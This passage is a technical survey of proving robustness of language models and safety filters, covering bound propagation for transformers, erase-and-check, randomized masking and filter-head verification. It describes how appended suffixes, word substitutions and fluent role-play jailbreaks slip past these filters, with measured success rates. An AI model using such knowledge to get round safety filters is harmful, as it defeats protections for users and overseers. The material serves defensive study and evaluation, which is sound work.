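If the surrogate $g$ has a maximum of 0.60 and differs from the real score by at most $\varepsilon = 0.10$, no real score can exceed 0.70, which rules out an attack at a threshold of 0.80. The prompt that maximizes $g$ would have a real score within $2\varepsilon$ of the true worst case.

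The error limit has to hold for every prompt, not just on average. Suppose the surrogate is exactly right on all but one of the 120,000 prompts in the family, and it scores that one at 0.05 instead of 0.95. Its average error is less than 0.00001, yet it misses the only attack. A random test of 1,000 prompts would probably not reveal the mistake.

Researchers usually fit surrogates to reduce average error. The 2023 method minimizes a measure of the difference between the surrogate's probabilities and the language model's, weighted by how often the language model produces each text. Texts that the language model almost never produces have almost no influence on the fit, and the odd suffixes that discrete search finds are often such texts.

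Recent surrogates imitate language models more closely, but their developers still judge them by average performance. *Learning Tractable Distributions Of Language Model Continuations* (2025) combines a hidden Markov model with a neural network that reads the preceding text, then tests how well the combination matches GPT-2 Large's probabilities for continuations and steers generation. *Learning Structured Reasoning via Tractable Trajectory Control* (2026) deliberately overfits its surrogate to mathematical reasoning because such reasoning differs greatly from ordinary text, and the narrower surrogate gave better control. To do this, it samples 2,000 beginnings from a collection of mathematics problems, generates 500 tokens from each and repeats the process 1,000 times. An evaluator could fit a surrogate to a family of prompts in the same way, but a close fit on the sampled prompts would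 not limit the error on the others.

These systems can guarantee properties of the text they generate, such as the presence of a required word. The program can check such a property in the text itself, so the guarantee holds even if the surrogate's probabilities are wrong. An attack score, however, depends on the language model's own probabilities, which can't be determined from the text alone.

Automata have been used as surrogates for longer. *Learning Deterministic Weighted Automata with Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2019) extracted deterministic automata from recurrent networks. The recurrence can find the exact most probable text of a given length under such an automaton. But the extraction tolerates small differences between probabilities, and the paper evaluates it by error rates and rankings, not by the largest error on any text.

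Lacroce, Panangaden and Rabusseau (2021), in *Extracting Weighted Automata for Approximate Minimization in Language Modelling*, came closer to the guarantee an evaluator needs. They measured error with the spectral norm of a matrix whose entries are the scores of individual texts, and bounding that norm also bounds the error on every text. However, their method works only for a one-letter alphabet, where there is only one text of each length and enumerating the family would be trivial.

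Without an error limit, a surrogate can still help find prompts to try. Dynamic programming can list an n-gram surrogate's 1,000 highest-scoring texts, and the highest real-model score among them is a valid lower bound on the worst case. Many of these texts may score lower on the real model than on the surrogate, since maximizing the surrogate's score favours texts whose scores it overestimates. For an upper bound, the evaluator would have to limit $f(x) - g(x)$ over the whole family. This requires a proof about the language model, which the surrogate was meant to avoid.

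## What can constraint solvers and bound calculations prove about a transformer?

An evaluator can also reason from the language model's weights, without a surrogate. A constraint solver takes an exact description of the network and searches for an input that reaches the threshold. A bound calculation computes a range that must contain every score the family can produce, without searching for an input.

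### Turning a network into constraints

Take a family in which each position of a text allows a few words. For position $i$ and word $w$, let $z_{i,w}$ be 1 if the text has $w$ there and 0 if not. Exactly one word fills each position, and the network reads that word's vector $\phi(w)$, so

$$\sum_w z_{i,w} = 1, \qquad x_i = \sum_w z_{i,w}\,\phi(w), \qquad z_{i,w} \in \{0,1\}.$$

A limit of two substitutions adds one constraint: the variables for words that differ from the original must sum to at most 2.

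Most of a network consists of weighted sums, which are already linear equations. Between them, many networks apply a ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with 0. If its input $a$ lies between $l < 0$ and $u > 0$, one yes-or-no variable $d$ is enough to describe its output $h$:

$$h \ge 0, \quad h \ge a, \quad h \le u\,d, \quad h \le a - l(1-d), \quad d \in \{0,1\}.$$

These constraints force $h = a$ when $d = 1$ and $h = 0$ when $d = 0$. The last constraint is $f(x) \ge \tau$, the condition being tested.

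A mixed-integer programming solver lets the yes-or-no variables take fractional values, which gives an upper bound, and then uses branch and bound to fix them at 0 or 1. A satisfiability-modulo-theories solver searches the yes-or-no choices much as a SAT solver does and checks whether the arithmetic is consistent with them. If the constraints are satisfiable, the solver returns a text that reaches the threshold, which proves that an attack exists, while unsatisfiable constraints prove that the family contains no attack. If the solver runs out of time, it proves neither.

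Choosing all the words determines whether each ReLU is active, so the solver never needs to consider more cases than there are texts in the family. It is faster than full enumeration only if its bounds let it discard many texts at once. In *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*, Huang, Stanforth and colleagues (2019) wrote the verification of text classifiers as an optimization problem of this kind, but used a relaxation because exact methods require a lot of computation and scale poorly.

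An "unsatisfiable" answer also depends on the solver's arithmetic. In tests reported in *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (Ataei, 2026), an optimization solver returned a supposed maximum below an achievable value in 230 of 60,154 cases. The errors were at most 0.00066, but a bound that is even slightly too low is not a proof. Ataei therefore computes a slightly higher bound that is valid no matter how inaccurate the solver's answer is.

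### Why softmax attention resists exact encoding

An attention head averages the tokens' values $v_j$, with weights that depend on the query–key scores $s_j$:

$$\text{output} = \frac{\sum_j e^{s_j} v_j}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}.$$

The weighting by $e^{s_j}$ divided by the sum of these exponentials is called softmax. Each score $s_j$ is a product of two quantities that both depend on the text, so linear constraints can't express it directly. Some solvers accept products but run more slowly with them. The exponential is also a problem, because no finite number of linear pieces reproduces it exactly over a range.

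Liao and colleagues published an exact mixed-integer method for transformers in 2023, but *Vertex-Softmax* (Rezazadeh and Davoodi, 2026) points out that it applies to sparsemax attention, which avoids the exponential. Sparsemax computes the weights by a rule made of linear pieces, so yes-or-no variables can describe it as they describe a ReLU. A proof about a sparsemax network doesn't carry over to a softmax network, the type most language models use.

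### Interval bound propagation

The simplest bound calculation replaces every number in the network with a range. Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, extended it to the operations that text models use:

1. At each position, find the lowest and highest value of each coordinate among the permitted words' vectors. These ranges form a box that contains all the vectors.
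2. For the upper bound of a weighted sum, use the top of the range where the weight is positive and the bottom where it is negative. Do the reverse for the lower bound.
3. For a ReLU, apply the function to both ends of the range.
4. For a product, multiply the ends in all four combinations and keep the lowest and highest results.
5. For the upper bound of an attention weight, give that token its highest score and every other token its lowest.
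6. Continue to the final score. If the top of its range is below the threshold, the family contains no attack.

Like ARC, the method is sound but can be loose, because its ranges include values that no text produces. Suppose a position allows two words, with vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), the attack score is $x_1 + x_2 - 1.5$, and an attack needs a score of at least 0. Both words score −0.5, so there is no attack. But the box around the two vectors includes the corner (1, 1), where the score is +0.5. This is a false alarm because no word has that vector. The constraint encoding gives −0.5 even if the word variables take fractional values, since they must still sum to 1.

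Later layers add their own errors. Suppose the network adds ReLU$(x_1 - x_2)$ and ReLU$(x_2 - x_1)$. Both words give a total of 1, and no point in the box gives more, because at most one of the two differences is positive. But each difference ranges from −1 to 1, so each ReLU ranges from 0 to 1. Interval arithmetic adds these ranges without accounting for the fact that both ReLUs depend on the same inputs, so it gives an upper bound of 2.

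### Word-substitution certificates in 2019

Jia and colleagues used these rules on IMDB film reviews, allowing up to eight similar words in place of each word. The median review had 10³¹ variants. On ordinarily trained networks, the bounds were too loose to certify almost anything, so the team also trained networks to minimize the upper bound on their worst-case error. As in the ARC tests, the true worst-case accuracy lies between the certified figure and the figure under a heuristic attack:

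| Model | Ordinary training: certified | Ordinary training: under attack | Certified training: certified | Certified training: under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of word vectors | 0.8% | 9.6% | 68.9% | 70.5% |
| Convolutional network | 0.1% | 7.9% | 74.2% | 75.0% |
| LSTM | 0.0% | 6.9% | 63.0% | 64.7% |

For the convolutional network, which combines information from neighbouring words, certifying 1,000 reviews took 5 seconds, while the attack took more than three hours. Certified training reduced the network's accuracy on unchanged reviews from 89% to 81%. It also needed an extra layer that learned to rearrange the word vectors so that boxes fitted them more closely. Without that layer, certified accuracy on the development reviews never exceeded 52.2%.

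The same paper includes an early attention model, though not a transformer, that judges whether one sentence follows from another. After certified training, the model was provably correct under every permitted substitution on 72.4% of test examples.

Huang and colleagues used a tighter region for families that allow only a few changes, because a box around all the permitted vectors also covers texts in which every word has changed. Their region has one corner for the original text and one for each possible single change, with that change multiplied by the maximum number of changes. If two changes are allowed, a text with changes $u$ and $v$ is the midpoint between the corners for $2u$ and $2v$, so the region contains it. The program runs every corner through the first layer, takes the lowest and highest results, and uses interval arithmetic for the later layers. In the two-word example, this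 gives the correct −0.5.

One study trained shallow convolutional networks on movie-review sentences and news texts. With up to three typing errors allowed, some sentences had as many as 1.4 million variants, few enough to enumerate, which made it possible to compare training methods by exact worst-case accuracy. A network trained on adversarial examples classified 74.9% of sentences correctly under a gradient-guided attack, but only 25.8% remained correct under every variant, so the attack had overstated the network's robustness by almost 50 percentage points. Interval training raised the exact figure to 73.1%. Its accuracy on unchanged sentences was 74.2%, compared with 79.8% for ordinary training.

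Interval bounds need only two passes through the network per sentence, however many variants the sentence has, but they were very loose on networks not trained for them. Moving synonyms' vectors closer together increased the number of examples the method could verify by up to 33.2%.

### Linear bounds and ReLU-catalyzed refinement

Linear relaxation bounds each number by a linear function of the inputs instead of a constant. For an input between −1 and 1, ReLU$(a)$ is at most $(a+1)/2$. In the network that adds two ReLUs, this gives

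$$\frac{x_1 - x_2 + 1}{2} + \frac{x_2 - x_1 + 1}{2} = 1.$$

The inputs cancel, so the bound is exact, whereas interval arithmetic gave 2. CROWN is a widely used method of this kind.

For the query–key products in attention, the bounds are planes. If $q$ lies between $q_L$ and $q_U$, and $k$ between $k_L$ and $k_U$, then

$$qk \le k_U q + q_L k - q_L k_U \quad\text{and}\quad qk \le k_L q + q_U k - q_U k_L.$$

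When both ranges run from 0 to 1, these bounds become $qk \le q$ and $qk \le k$. At $q = 1$ and $k = 0$, the true product is 0, but the plane $q$ gives 1. The plane $k$ also gives 1 at $q = 0$ and $k = 1$, where the product is again 0. Taking the lower plane at every point would give a tighter bound, but that bound would not be linear, and the number of planes to track would grow exponentially with the number of operations.

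A 2020 method by Shi and colleagues always uses the first plane. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (Liu, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) replaces it with a weighted average of the two planes. The lower of the two planes equals the first plane minus a ReLU, so the method can use existing techniques for choosing the slope of a ReLU's linear bound. Any weight $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 keeps the bound sound. A fast version picks 0 or 1 for each product by a simple rule. A slower version adjusts all the weights by gradient descent and stops as soon as the bound proves the claim.

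They tested sentiment classifiers with one to six transformer layers, and TinyBERT, a compact four-layer model. In each of 1,400 tasks, the program looked for the largest radius within which one word's vector could move without changing the classification. These are the average times per task, in seconds, on the movie-review sentences:

| Model | Fixed plane | Rule | Gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|
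| 1 layer | 0.06 | 0.09 | 5.8 |
| 2 layers | 0.17 | 0.26 | 14.7 |
| 3 layers | 1.1 | 1.8 | 101.7 |
| 6 layers | 11.4 | 12.6 | 973.5 |
| TinyBERT | 4.3 | 5.3 | 281.1 |

With one layer, the three methods certified similar radii. With six layers, gradient descent certified radii up to 3.6 times as large as the fixed plane did, and the rule certified radii up to 1.8 times as large as the fixed plane did. These results aren't comparable with the 2019 percentages, because Liu and colleagues measured radii rather than the share of sentences that withstand a given set of substitutions.

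### Embedding regions and actual words

A larger certified radius doesn't necessarily cover more texts. Liu and colleagues measure distance by adding up the changes in each coordinate, so words with the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) would be 2 apart. If (0, 1) were the nearest synonym of (1, 0), a proof for every vector within 0.5 of (1, 0) would cover no substitution, and neither would a proof with a radius of 1. A radius of 2 would include the synonym, but also vectors such as (3, 0), which may belong to no word and can cause false alarms.

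Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a region of this kind may contain few meaningful words, which limits what their certificates imply for text. They suggest combining their method with others that draw a box around chosen words. The 2019 regions are built to contain every permitted word, so those certificates apply to actual texts, but only to texts made with the listed substitutions.

### Solving the softmax step exactly

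Rezazadeh and Davoodi improve a different part of the calculation. Suppose a program must find the highest possible attention-weighted average of the tokens' values, given a fixed value for each token and a range for each attention score $s$. Take three tokens with values 1, 0.5 and 0, each with $e^{s}$ between 1 and 3. Interval arithmetic bounds each token's share of attention separately, at 3/(3 + 1 + 1) = 0.6, which gives an upper bound of 0.6 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.9 on the average. This bound is too high, because the shares must sum to 1 and so can't all be 0.6.

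Raising a token's score increases the average exactly when the token's value is above the average. At the maximum, then, every token above the average has its highest score and every token below it has its lowest. Once the program has sorted the tokens by value, it only has to decide how many to raise:

| Tokens at their highest score | None | First | First two | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted average | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.50 |

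The exact maximum is 0.70. With 128 tokens, the program compares 129 averages instead of the 2¹²⁸ combinations of highest and lowest scores.

Rezazadeh and Davoodi added this step to CROWN and tested it on small image classifiers with one attention block. They let every pixel change by up to a fixed amount on a scale from 0 to 1. The first two rows show the share of correctly classified images that each method certified, and the third counts every image:

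| Task | Permitted change | CROWN | With the exact step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten 0 or 1, 16 tokens | 0.03 | 20.3% | 77.8% |
| All ten digits, 16 tokens | 0.02 | 3.3% | 12.9% |
| Clothing, full block | 0.02 | 5.6% | 14.0% |

On some small synthetic attention blocks, the method took 0.03 to 0.07 seconds per case. Branch and bound took 268 to 395 seconds and certified fewer cases, even with a limit of ten minutes per case. On a full block, computing the score ranges and other inputs to the exact step raised the time per image from 0.11 to 1.13 seconds. In a synthetic test, the share of cases the method certified fell from 18% with four tokens to 0.7% with 16 and zero with 32 or more.

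Rezazadeh and Davoodi prove that no sound method can get a tighter bound from separate score ranges alone. Ataei describes how those ranges leave out the way a token's score and value change together. If moving a token's vector raises its score but lowers its value, the separate ranges still allow the highest score to be paired with the highest value, although no input produces both.

### An exact worst case for one attention head

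Ataei also shows that, for a single attention head, a list of actual words is easier to handle than the box around their vectors. The worst case over boxes is NP-hard to find, even with two tokens, but with a list of permitted words at each position it takes only polynomial time. The method asks whether the head's output can exceed some level $\lambda$. Because the output is a weighted average, it does so exactly when

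$$\sum_j e^{s_j}(v_j - \lambda) > 0.$$

Once the word at the query position is fixed, each term depends on a single word, so the program can choose the best word at every position separately. Here is an example with two positions:

| Position | Word | $e^{s}$ | Value | Term at $\lambda$ = 0.65 | Term at $\lambda$ = 0.60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 1 | 1.0 | 0.35 | 0.40 |
| 1 | B | 3 | 0.8 | 0.45 | 0.60 |
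| 2 | C | 1 | 0.0 | −0.65 | −0.60 |
| 2 | D | 2 | 0.2 | −0.90 | −0.80 |

At a level of 0.65, the best terms are 0.45 and −0.65. Their sum is negative, so no text reaches that level. At 0.60, the best terms sum to zero, so the worst case is exactly 0.60, reached by the text B–C. For the earlier family with 20 positions and five possible words at each, the program computes only 480 terms per level.

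This separation works for one head applied directly to the input. A layer adds up the outputs of several heads, each with its own denominator, and in the next layer every token's vector depends on many words, so the terms no longer separate.

For vectors that vary over continuous regions, Ataei uses a relaxation that treats products of uncertain quantities as separate variables. On the heads of GPT-2 small, a 12-layer language model from 2019, its bounds were typically four to twenty times tighter than those of linear methods. The median time for one head was 22 seconds with five tokens and 382 seconds with 13, and the model has 144 heads. Each bound covers only one head, so a further calculation must combine them to bound the model's final output.

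### Proving that a prompt overwhelms the rest

In *Provably Overwhelming Transformer Models with Designed Inputs*, Stambler, Nezhadi and Coudron (2025) aim to prove a statement about all possible texts of a given length. Their prompt has a fixed string, a free string and a fixed final token. The fixed string "overwhelms" the model if the most probable next token is the same whatever the free string contains.

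Their proof compares two numbers. The model computes a score called a logit for each vocabulary entry, and the entry with the highest logit is the most probable. The worst-case deviation $W$ is the most that any logit can differ between two members of the family:

$$W = \max_{x, x' \in X}\; \max_k \left| M_k(x) - M_k(x') \right|,$$

where $M_k(x)$ is the logit of entry $k$. The program runs the model on any one member and measures the lead of the highest logit over the next. If $W$ is less than half that lead, the top token can't change. For example, if the two highest logits are 9 and 5 and $W$ is 1.8, the first never falls below 7.2 and no other rises above 6.8.

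To bound $W$, the program limits how much attention the final token can pay to the free string. Let $A_{\text{free}}$ be the largest possible sum of $e^{s_j}$ over the free tokens and $A_{\text{fix}}$ the smallest possible sum over the fixed ones. The free tokens' share of attention is then at most

$$\frac{A_{\text{free}}}{A_{\text{free}} + A_{\text{fix}}}.$$

If each of 500 fixed tokens contributes at least 1 and each of 20 free tokens contributes at most 5, the free tokens' share of the total is at most 100/600, or one sixth. The program combines this with bounds on the token vectors and on how much the remaining operations can magnify a change. In this model, changing the free string also affects the normalization of the fixed tokens' vectors, so the calculation must account for this.

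Stambler and colleagues ran their experiments on a narrower family, in which the free string is any reordering of a given text. Reordering leaves the normalization unchanged, so only attention can vary, through the tokens' positions. To find the largest sum for the free tokens, the program solves a linear program. Let $x_{j,t}$ be 1 if token $t$ stands at position $j$, and let $s_{j,t}$ be its attention score there:

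$$\max \sum_{j,t} e^{s_{j,t}}\, x_{j,t}, \qquad \sum_t x_{j,t} = 1, \quad \sum_j x_{j,t} = 1, \quad x_{j,t} \ge 0.$$

The linear program's constraints put one token at each position and use each token once. A simpler method takes the best token for every position, even if that uses the same token twice. Suppose token a contributes 4 at the first position and 3 at the second, while token b contributes 2 at either. The simpler method gives 4 + 3 = 7, but the linear program gives 4 + 2 = 6 by placing a first and b second. Allowing fractional values doesn't change the maximum, because this is the assignment problem, which always has an optimal solution in whole numbers. The looseness of the final bound comes from later steps.

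The team tested a one-layer model trained on news text, with vectors of 512 numbers. The fixed strings had up to 500 tokens and consisted of random tokens, news sentences or a repeated phrase. The free string could be any reordering of a passage from *Hamlet* or of a sentence by Hemingway. The *Hamlet* passage can be ordered in more than 10²⁴ ways. The program proved that overwhelming occurred in some cases, and the bound on $W$ dropped sharply at around 180 and 350 tokens. In some settings the proof still held as the model generated more tokens, but with news sentences it failed after a few.

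The theorem for arbitrary free strings is much stronger than the one for reorderings, but the experiments didn't test it. Both kinds of proof cover only the most probable next token, so they don't apply to a model that samples its replies. Overwhelming is also a stronger property than a safety evaluator would usually want to prove, because a chatbot that ignores the user's message is useless. A bound on how much the attack score can vary would be more useful, because one low score could then rule out attacks across the whole family.

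### Why errors grow with depth

When a layer rotates a pair of numbers by 45 degrees, the box of possible pairs tilts but doesn't grow. Interval arithmetic can only represent upright boxes, so it encloses the tilted box in a new one that is $\sqrt{2}$ times as wide. After six such layers the box is eight times too wide, and after 32 layers it is 65,536 times too wide.

Linear bounds handle a rotation exactly, but not a query–key product. The first plane exceeds the true product by

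$$(q - q_L)(k_U - k),$$

which can be as large as the width of one range times the width of the other. Doubling both widths therefore quadruples the largest possible error. The error widens the ranges that enter the next layer, where the planes fit less closely still. Ataei finds a related loss in all methods that bound one operation at a time: they add up the worst cases of separate operations, even if no input causes all of them together.

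The largest whole transformer in these tests is Liu and colleagues' six-layer classifier, which has roughly 9 million weights apart from its word vectors. Llama-2-7B has 32 layers and about 700 times as many weights. The tests were also much easier than a search for the worst prompt, because only one word's vector could change and the classifier chose only between positive and negative. Stambler and colleagues say that their method extends to several layers in principle, but that its bounds then become too loose to be useful.

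## Can a safety filter be certified when the language model cannot?

Many chatbots come with a safety filter that screens prompts or responses. Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, point out that a jailbreak of such a system succeeds only if the filter lets the exchange through and the model gives a harmful response. So if a filter provably blocks every prompt in a family, the family contains no successful attack, and proving this doesn't require bounding the model's output.

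Most modern filters are transformers too, and bounds on a whole transformer quickly become too loose to use. To avoid such bounds, one approach wraps the filter in a procedure that is robust by design, and another verifies only the filter's last step.

### Erase-and-check

*Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) considers an attacker who adds up to $d$ tokens to a harmful request. In the simplest case, the attacker adds them all at the end. The paper's procedure, erase-and-check, runs the filter on the prompt as received, then on the prompt without its last token, without its last two, and so on up to $d$. It blocks the prompt if the filter flags any of these versions.

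The proof takes three steps:

1. Let $P$ be a harmful request that the filter flags, and let the attacker send $P + \alpha$, where $\alpha$ has at most $d$ tokens.
2. Erasing exactly the tokens of $\alpha$ leaves $P$, so the filter checks $P$ itself.
3. The filter flags $P$, so erase-and-check blocks $P + \alpha$.

If the filter's verdicts are partly random, the same argument gives

$$\Pr[\text{erase-and-check blocks } P + \alpha] \ge \Pr[\text{the filter flags } P].$$

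To measure the certified detection rate, an evaluator therefore needs only unaltered harmful requests. With $d = 20$, the procedure runs 21 checks on each incoming prompt, and the proof covers all roughly $10^{90}$ suffixes an attacker could build from 32,000 tokens. This is consistent with the earlier result that a black-box score requires testing every prompt, which concerns a score the evaluator has to take as given. Here the designer defines the score as the highest filter score of any shortened version, so adding tokens can't bring it below the score of $P$.

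Kumar and colleagues tried two filters. Llama 2, instructed to classify prompts, flagged 92% of the 520 harmful requests in the standard AdvBench collection. DistilBERT, a much smaller model that they trained for the task, flagged all 120 requests held back for testing. These rates are also the certified rates for any $d$. Without the certified procedure, DistilBERT detected none of the requests once a GCG attack had added 12 tokens.

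One flagged version is enough to flag the whole prompt because attackers only want harmful prompts to look safe. Many other certificates use a majority vote over altered copies of the input, which protects against errors in both directions. Kumar and colleagues show that a majority vote over the same shortened versions could not certify additions longer than $d/2$ tokens.

Step 2 assumes that the boundary between the request and the addition falls between two tokens. If the provider re-encodes the incoming text, the tokens on either side of the boundary can merge, as in the "pipeline" example. Erasing whole tokens then cannot recover the original request. Erasing characters instead would repair the proof but require more checks.

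### Cost and false alarms

The number of checks depends on where the attacker may put the additions. For a 43-token prompt and $d = 3$:

| Where the additions can be | Versions to check |
|---|---|
| At the end | 1 + 3 = 4 |
| In one block anywhere | 1 + 43 + 42 + 41 = 127 |
| At any positions | 1 + 43 + 903 + 12,341 = 13,288 |

In the last row, the procedure has to erase every possible set of up to three tokens. Allowing six additions instead of three raises the number of checks to 7.2 million. A 1,000-token prompt would need about 167 million checks even with $d = 3$, but still only four if tokens could be added only at the end.

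These are the results for DistilBERT on 120 harmless prompts, using one graphics processor:

| Additions covered | Time per prompt | Harmless prompts allowed |
|---|---|---|
| One block of up to 30 tokens | 0.30 s | 98.3% |
| Up to 2 tokens at any positions | 0.32 s | 100% |
| Up to 4 tokens at any positions | 4.59 s | 100% |
| Up to 6 tokens at any positions | 28.11 s | 99.2% |

The harmless prompts averaged 14 tokens, so checking ordinary messages would often take much longer. Kumar and colleagues also tested faster variants that check only some of the versions. One checked a random 30% and caught more than 90% of GCG attacks on the filter, but a variant has no certificate if it may skip the original request.

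Every extra check is another chance to flag a harmless prompt. If a filter wrongly flagged one text in 10,000 and its errors were independent, 13,288 checks would block nearly three quarters of harmless prompts. Errors on nearly identical texts are far from independent, so fewer would be blocked in practice. Kumar and colleagues also trained DistilBERT to treat shortened harmless prompts as harmless. Llama 2, which had no such training, allowed 97% of harmless prompts when the procedure erased up to 20 tokens from the end, but it did noticeably worse when the erased block could be anywhere.

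The false-alarm rates are probably too low. ChatGPT wrote the harmless prompts, on subjects like Marie Curie and solar energy, and few of them resemble a harmful request. Real users ask things like "How do I kill a Python process?", which becomes a question about killing a snake if the last word is erased. If the filter flags the shorter question, erase-and-check also blocks the longer one, but if the filter allows it, the shorter question has no certificate. Any filter faces this conflict when a few added words turn a harmful request into a harmless one.

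*Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar objection. If someone adds a sentence to a harmful prompt asking the model to refuse and explain the danger, the whole prompt is arguably safe, but a certificate that covers additions of any length would still require the filter to block it.

### Replaced words and rewritten requests

Erase-and-check doesn't cover attacks that replace a word of the request, because erasing words can't restore the original one. Chen and colleagues certify filters against replacements. One of their filters makes many copies of the prompt, masks each token in each copy with probability $\beta$, and blocks the prompt if the share of copies that a detector flags exceeds a threshold.

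Suppose the attacker replaces $d$ tokens. In a share $\beta^d$ of the copies, the masks hide all $d$ positions, and there the altered prompt looks exactly like the original. Let $p$ be the share of the original's copies that the detector flags. At most $1 - \beta^d$ of the copies leave one of those positions visible, so the share flagged for the altered prompt is at least

$$p - (1 - \beta^d).$$

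With $\beta = 0.1$ and $p = 0.995$, this gives 0.995 − 0.99 = 0.005 for two replacements. For three it gives a negative number, which proves nothing.

The bound of 0.005 is useful only because Chen and colleagues set the threshold at 0.000046, so the filter blocks a prompt if about one copy in 22,000 is flagged. At this threshold, a detector based on GPT-4o was certified against an average of two replacements per AdvBench request. On a smaller set of tests, raising the threshold to 0.1 reduced the average number of certified replacements to zero. Each certificate holds with 99% confidence rather than certainty, because the team estimated $p$ from a million random copies.

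Such short requests leave little room for improvement. The team estimates that replacing about three well-chosen tokens removes the harmful meaning of an average AdvBench request, so the filter ought to allow the altered request.

An attacker can also rewrite the whole request, which neither certificate covers. *Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026) tested six open models on 100 fluent jailbreak prompts, such as role-play scenes and hypothetical scenarios. On average, 13.33% of the attacks succeeded without a filter and 13.16% with erase-and-check. The result was the same whether erase-and-check erased up to 10%, 30% or 50% of the prompt. It erased only from the end, so a fictional scene placed before the request would have remained in every version it checked.

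The two averages are less precise than they look. With erase-and-check, the measured success rate on one model, DeepSeek-r1, rose from 0% to 11%. A filter that only blocks prompts can't raise this rate, so part of the result must come from random variation in the responses or from how the team implemented the defence. These results don't contradict the theorem, because it doesn't cover such prompts. But people write jailbreaks like these, so a certified rate of 92% or 100% is a poor measure of how many real attacks the filter would stop.

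### Verifying the last step of a filter

Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Red-Teaming*, set out to verify filters as they are, without a procedure around them. In their filters, a transformer turns the text into a vector $x$, and a final step called the head computes the score

$$f(x) = \sigma(w \cdot x + b).$$

The function $\sigma$ always increases and maps any number to one between 0 and 1. The filter flags the text if the score is above a threshold $\tau$. Kezins and colleagues verify only the head, not the transformer.

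Certifying the filter also requires a definition of "harmful" in terms of vectors. The definition used is a box around the vectors that the transformer produces from known harmful texts, spanning the lowest to the highest value of each coordinate. If every point in the box scores above $\tau$, the filter flags every text whose vector falls inside it.

Finding the lowest score in the box requires no search. Interval arithmetic is exact for a single weighted sum over a box, so if coordinate $i$ ranges from $l_i$ to $u_i$, the lowest value before $\sigma$ is

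$$z_{\min} = b + \sum_i \min(w_i l_i, w_i u_i).$$

Since $\sigma$ always increases, the lowest score is exactly $\sigma(z_{\min})$. The calculation takes one step per coordinate.

A box can contain a lot of empty space, which rotating it can reduce. Suppose three harmful texts have the vectors (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3), and the head flags a text when $x_1 - x_2 + 0.5$ is above 0. All three give 0.5, so the filter flags them. The upright box also contains (1, 3), which gives −1.5, so the proof fails. If we turn the axes by 45 degrees, one axis runs along the line through the three vectors and the other runs across it. The vectors don't vary across the line, so the box shrinks to a segment of the line, where every point gives 0.5, and the proof succeeds. Kezins and colleagues find suitable axes with singular value decomposition, a standard way to find the directions in which data vary most.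 They rotate the weights in the same way, which leaves every score unchanged.

### What the failed boxes show

Kezins and colleagues trained three filters, based on BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B, and built the boxes from 10,000 harmful records in Toxigen, a collection of toxic statements. They tried a single box around all the records and several smaller boxes around clusters of them, each with two thresholds. No configuration passed, because there was always a point that the filter would miss.

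This result was certain in advance for the single boxes, because each one encloses every record, including those the filter misses. The lowest score among the 10,000 records was 0.070 for BERT, where the lower of the two thresholds was 0.13. It was 0.002 for GPT-2, with a lower threshold of 0.15, and 0.003 for Llama, with a lower threshold of 0.80. Kezins and colleagues correctly cite these low scores as evidence that the gaps in the filters are real, but running the filters on the records would have been enough to find those gaps.

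The clusters can leave some records out, so the smaller boxes could in principle have passed. Their failure is harder to interpret. The worst point in a box combines the least favourable value of each of the 4,096 coordinates in Llama's vectors, and there may be no text that produces that combination or anything close to it. Kezins and colleagues acknowledge that they can't turn a point back into a prompt. A failed box, like a loose upper bound, therefore doesn't prove that an attack exists.

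A box that passed would also have missed many harmful texts. Kezins and colleagues built boxes from 9,900 records and checked how many of 100 new harmful records fell inside. A single box captured 83% of them for GPT-2 but only 23% for Llama, and using several boxes raised Llama's figure to at most 28%. They conclude that Llama's representations of harm are widely spread.

The number of coordinates may explain much of this. In any one coordinate, a new vector from the same source falls outside the range of 9,900 earlier ones about once in 5,000 times. If the coordinates were independent, a new vector would stay within all 4,096 ranges only 44% of the time. With the 768 coordinates of the smallest GPT-2, it would stay within all the ranges 86% of the time, close to the measured 83%.

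Checking whether a text's vector falls in the box also requires running the transformer on that text, and the head can then compute the actual score with almost no extra work.

### Probabilistic coverage

Kezins and colleagues also replaced the boxes with a Gaussian mixture, a sum of Gaussian distributions fitted to the harmful vectors. A linear head turns each Gaussian into a one-dimensional Gaussian of scores (before $\sigma$), so a short formula gives the share of the fitted distribution that the filter would flag. At the threshold that best balanced misses against false alarms, the share was 90% for GPT-2, 80% for Llama and 55% for BERT.

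The filters' accuracy on 100 harmful and 100 harmless records provides a check:

| Filter and threshold | Coverage of the fitted distribution | Harmful records flagged | Harmless records flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, balanced | 55% | 86 of 100 | 6 of 100 |
| BERT, lower | 100% | 100 of 100 | 59 of 100 |
| GPT-2, balanced | 90% | 85 of 100 | 25 of 100 |
| GPT-2, lower | 98% | 100 of 100 | 83 of 100 |
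| Llama, both the same | 80% | 100 of 100 | 3 of 100 |

The team chose the thresholds on these same 200 records, so the filters look somewhat better here than they would on new ones. Even so, BERT flagged 86% of real harmful records although the fitted distribution implies 55%, which suggests that the distribution describes its vectors poorly. Llama ranks first on real records but second on coverage. Counting how many of the 10,000 records each filter flags would measure the same thing more directly. BERT's 100% coverage at the lower threshold is not a guarantee, because the record that scored 0.070 would still get through.

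A statistical certificate would be more useful if it covered real texts. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) describes one for filters made of a general-purpose model and an instruction. The method generates many candidate instructions, keeps those whose rate of missed attacks is below a chosen limit, with a statistical correction for the number of candidates, and then picks the one that blocks the fewest harmless prompts. The certificate limits the average miss rate on attacks like those in the test data. A filter that misses 1% of attacks may still miss the same ones every time, so an attacker who finds one can keep using it.

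### From the filter to the whole system

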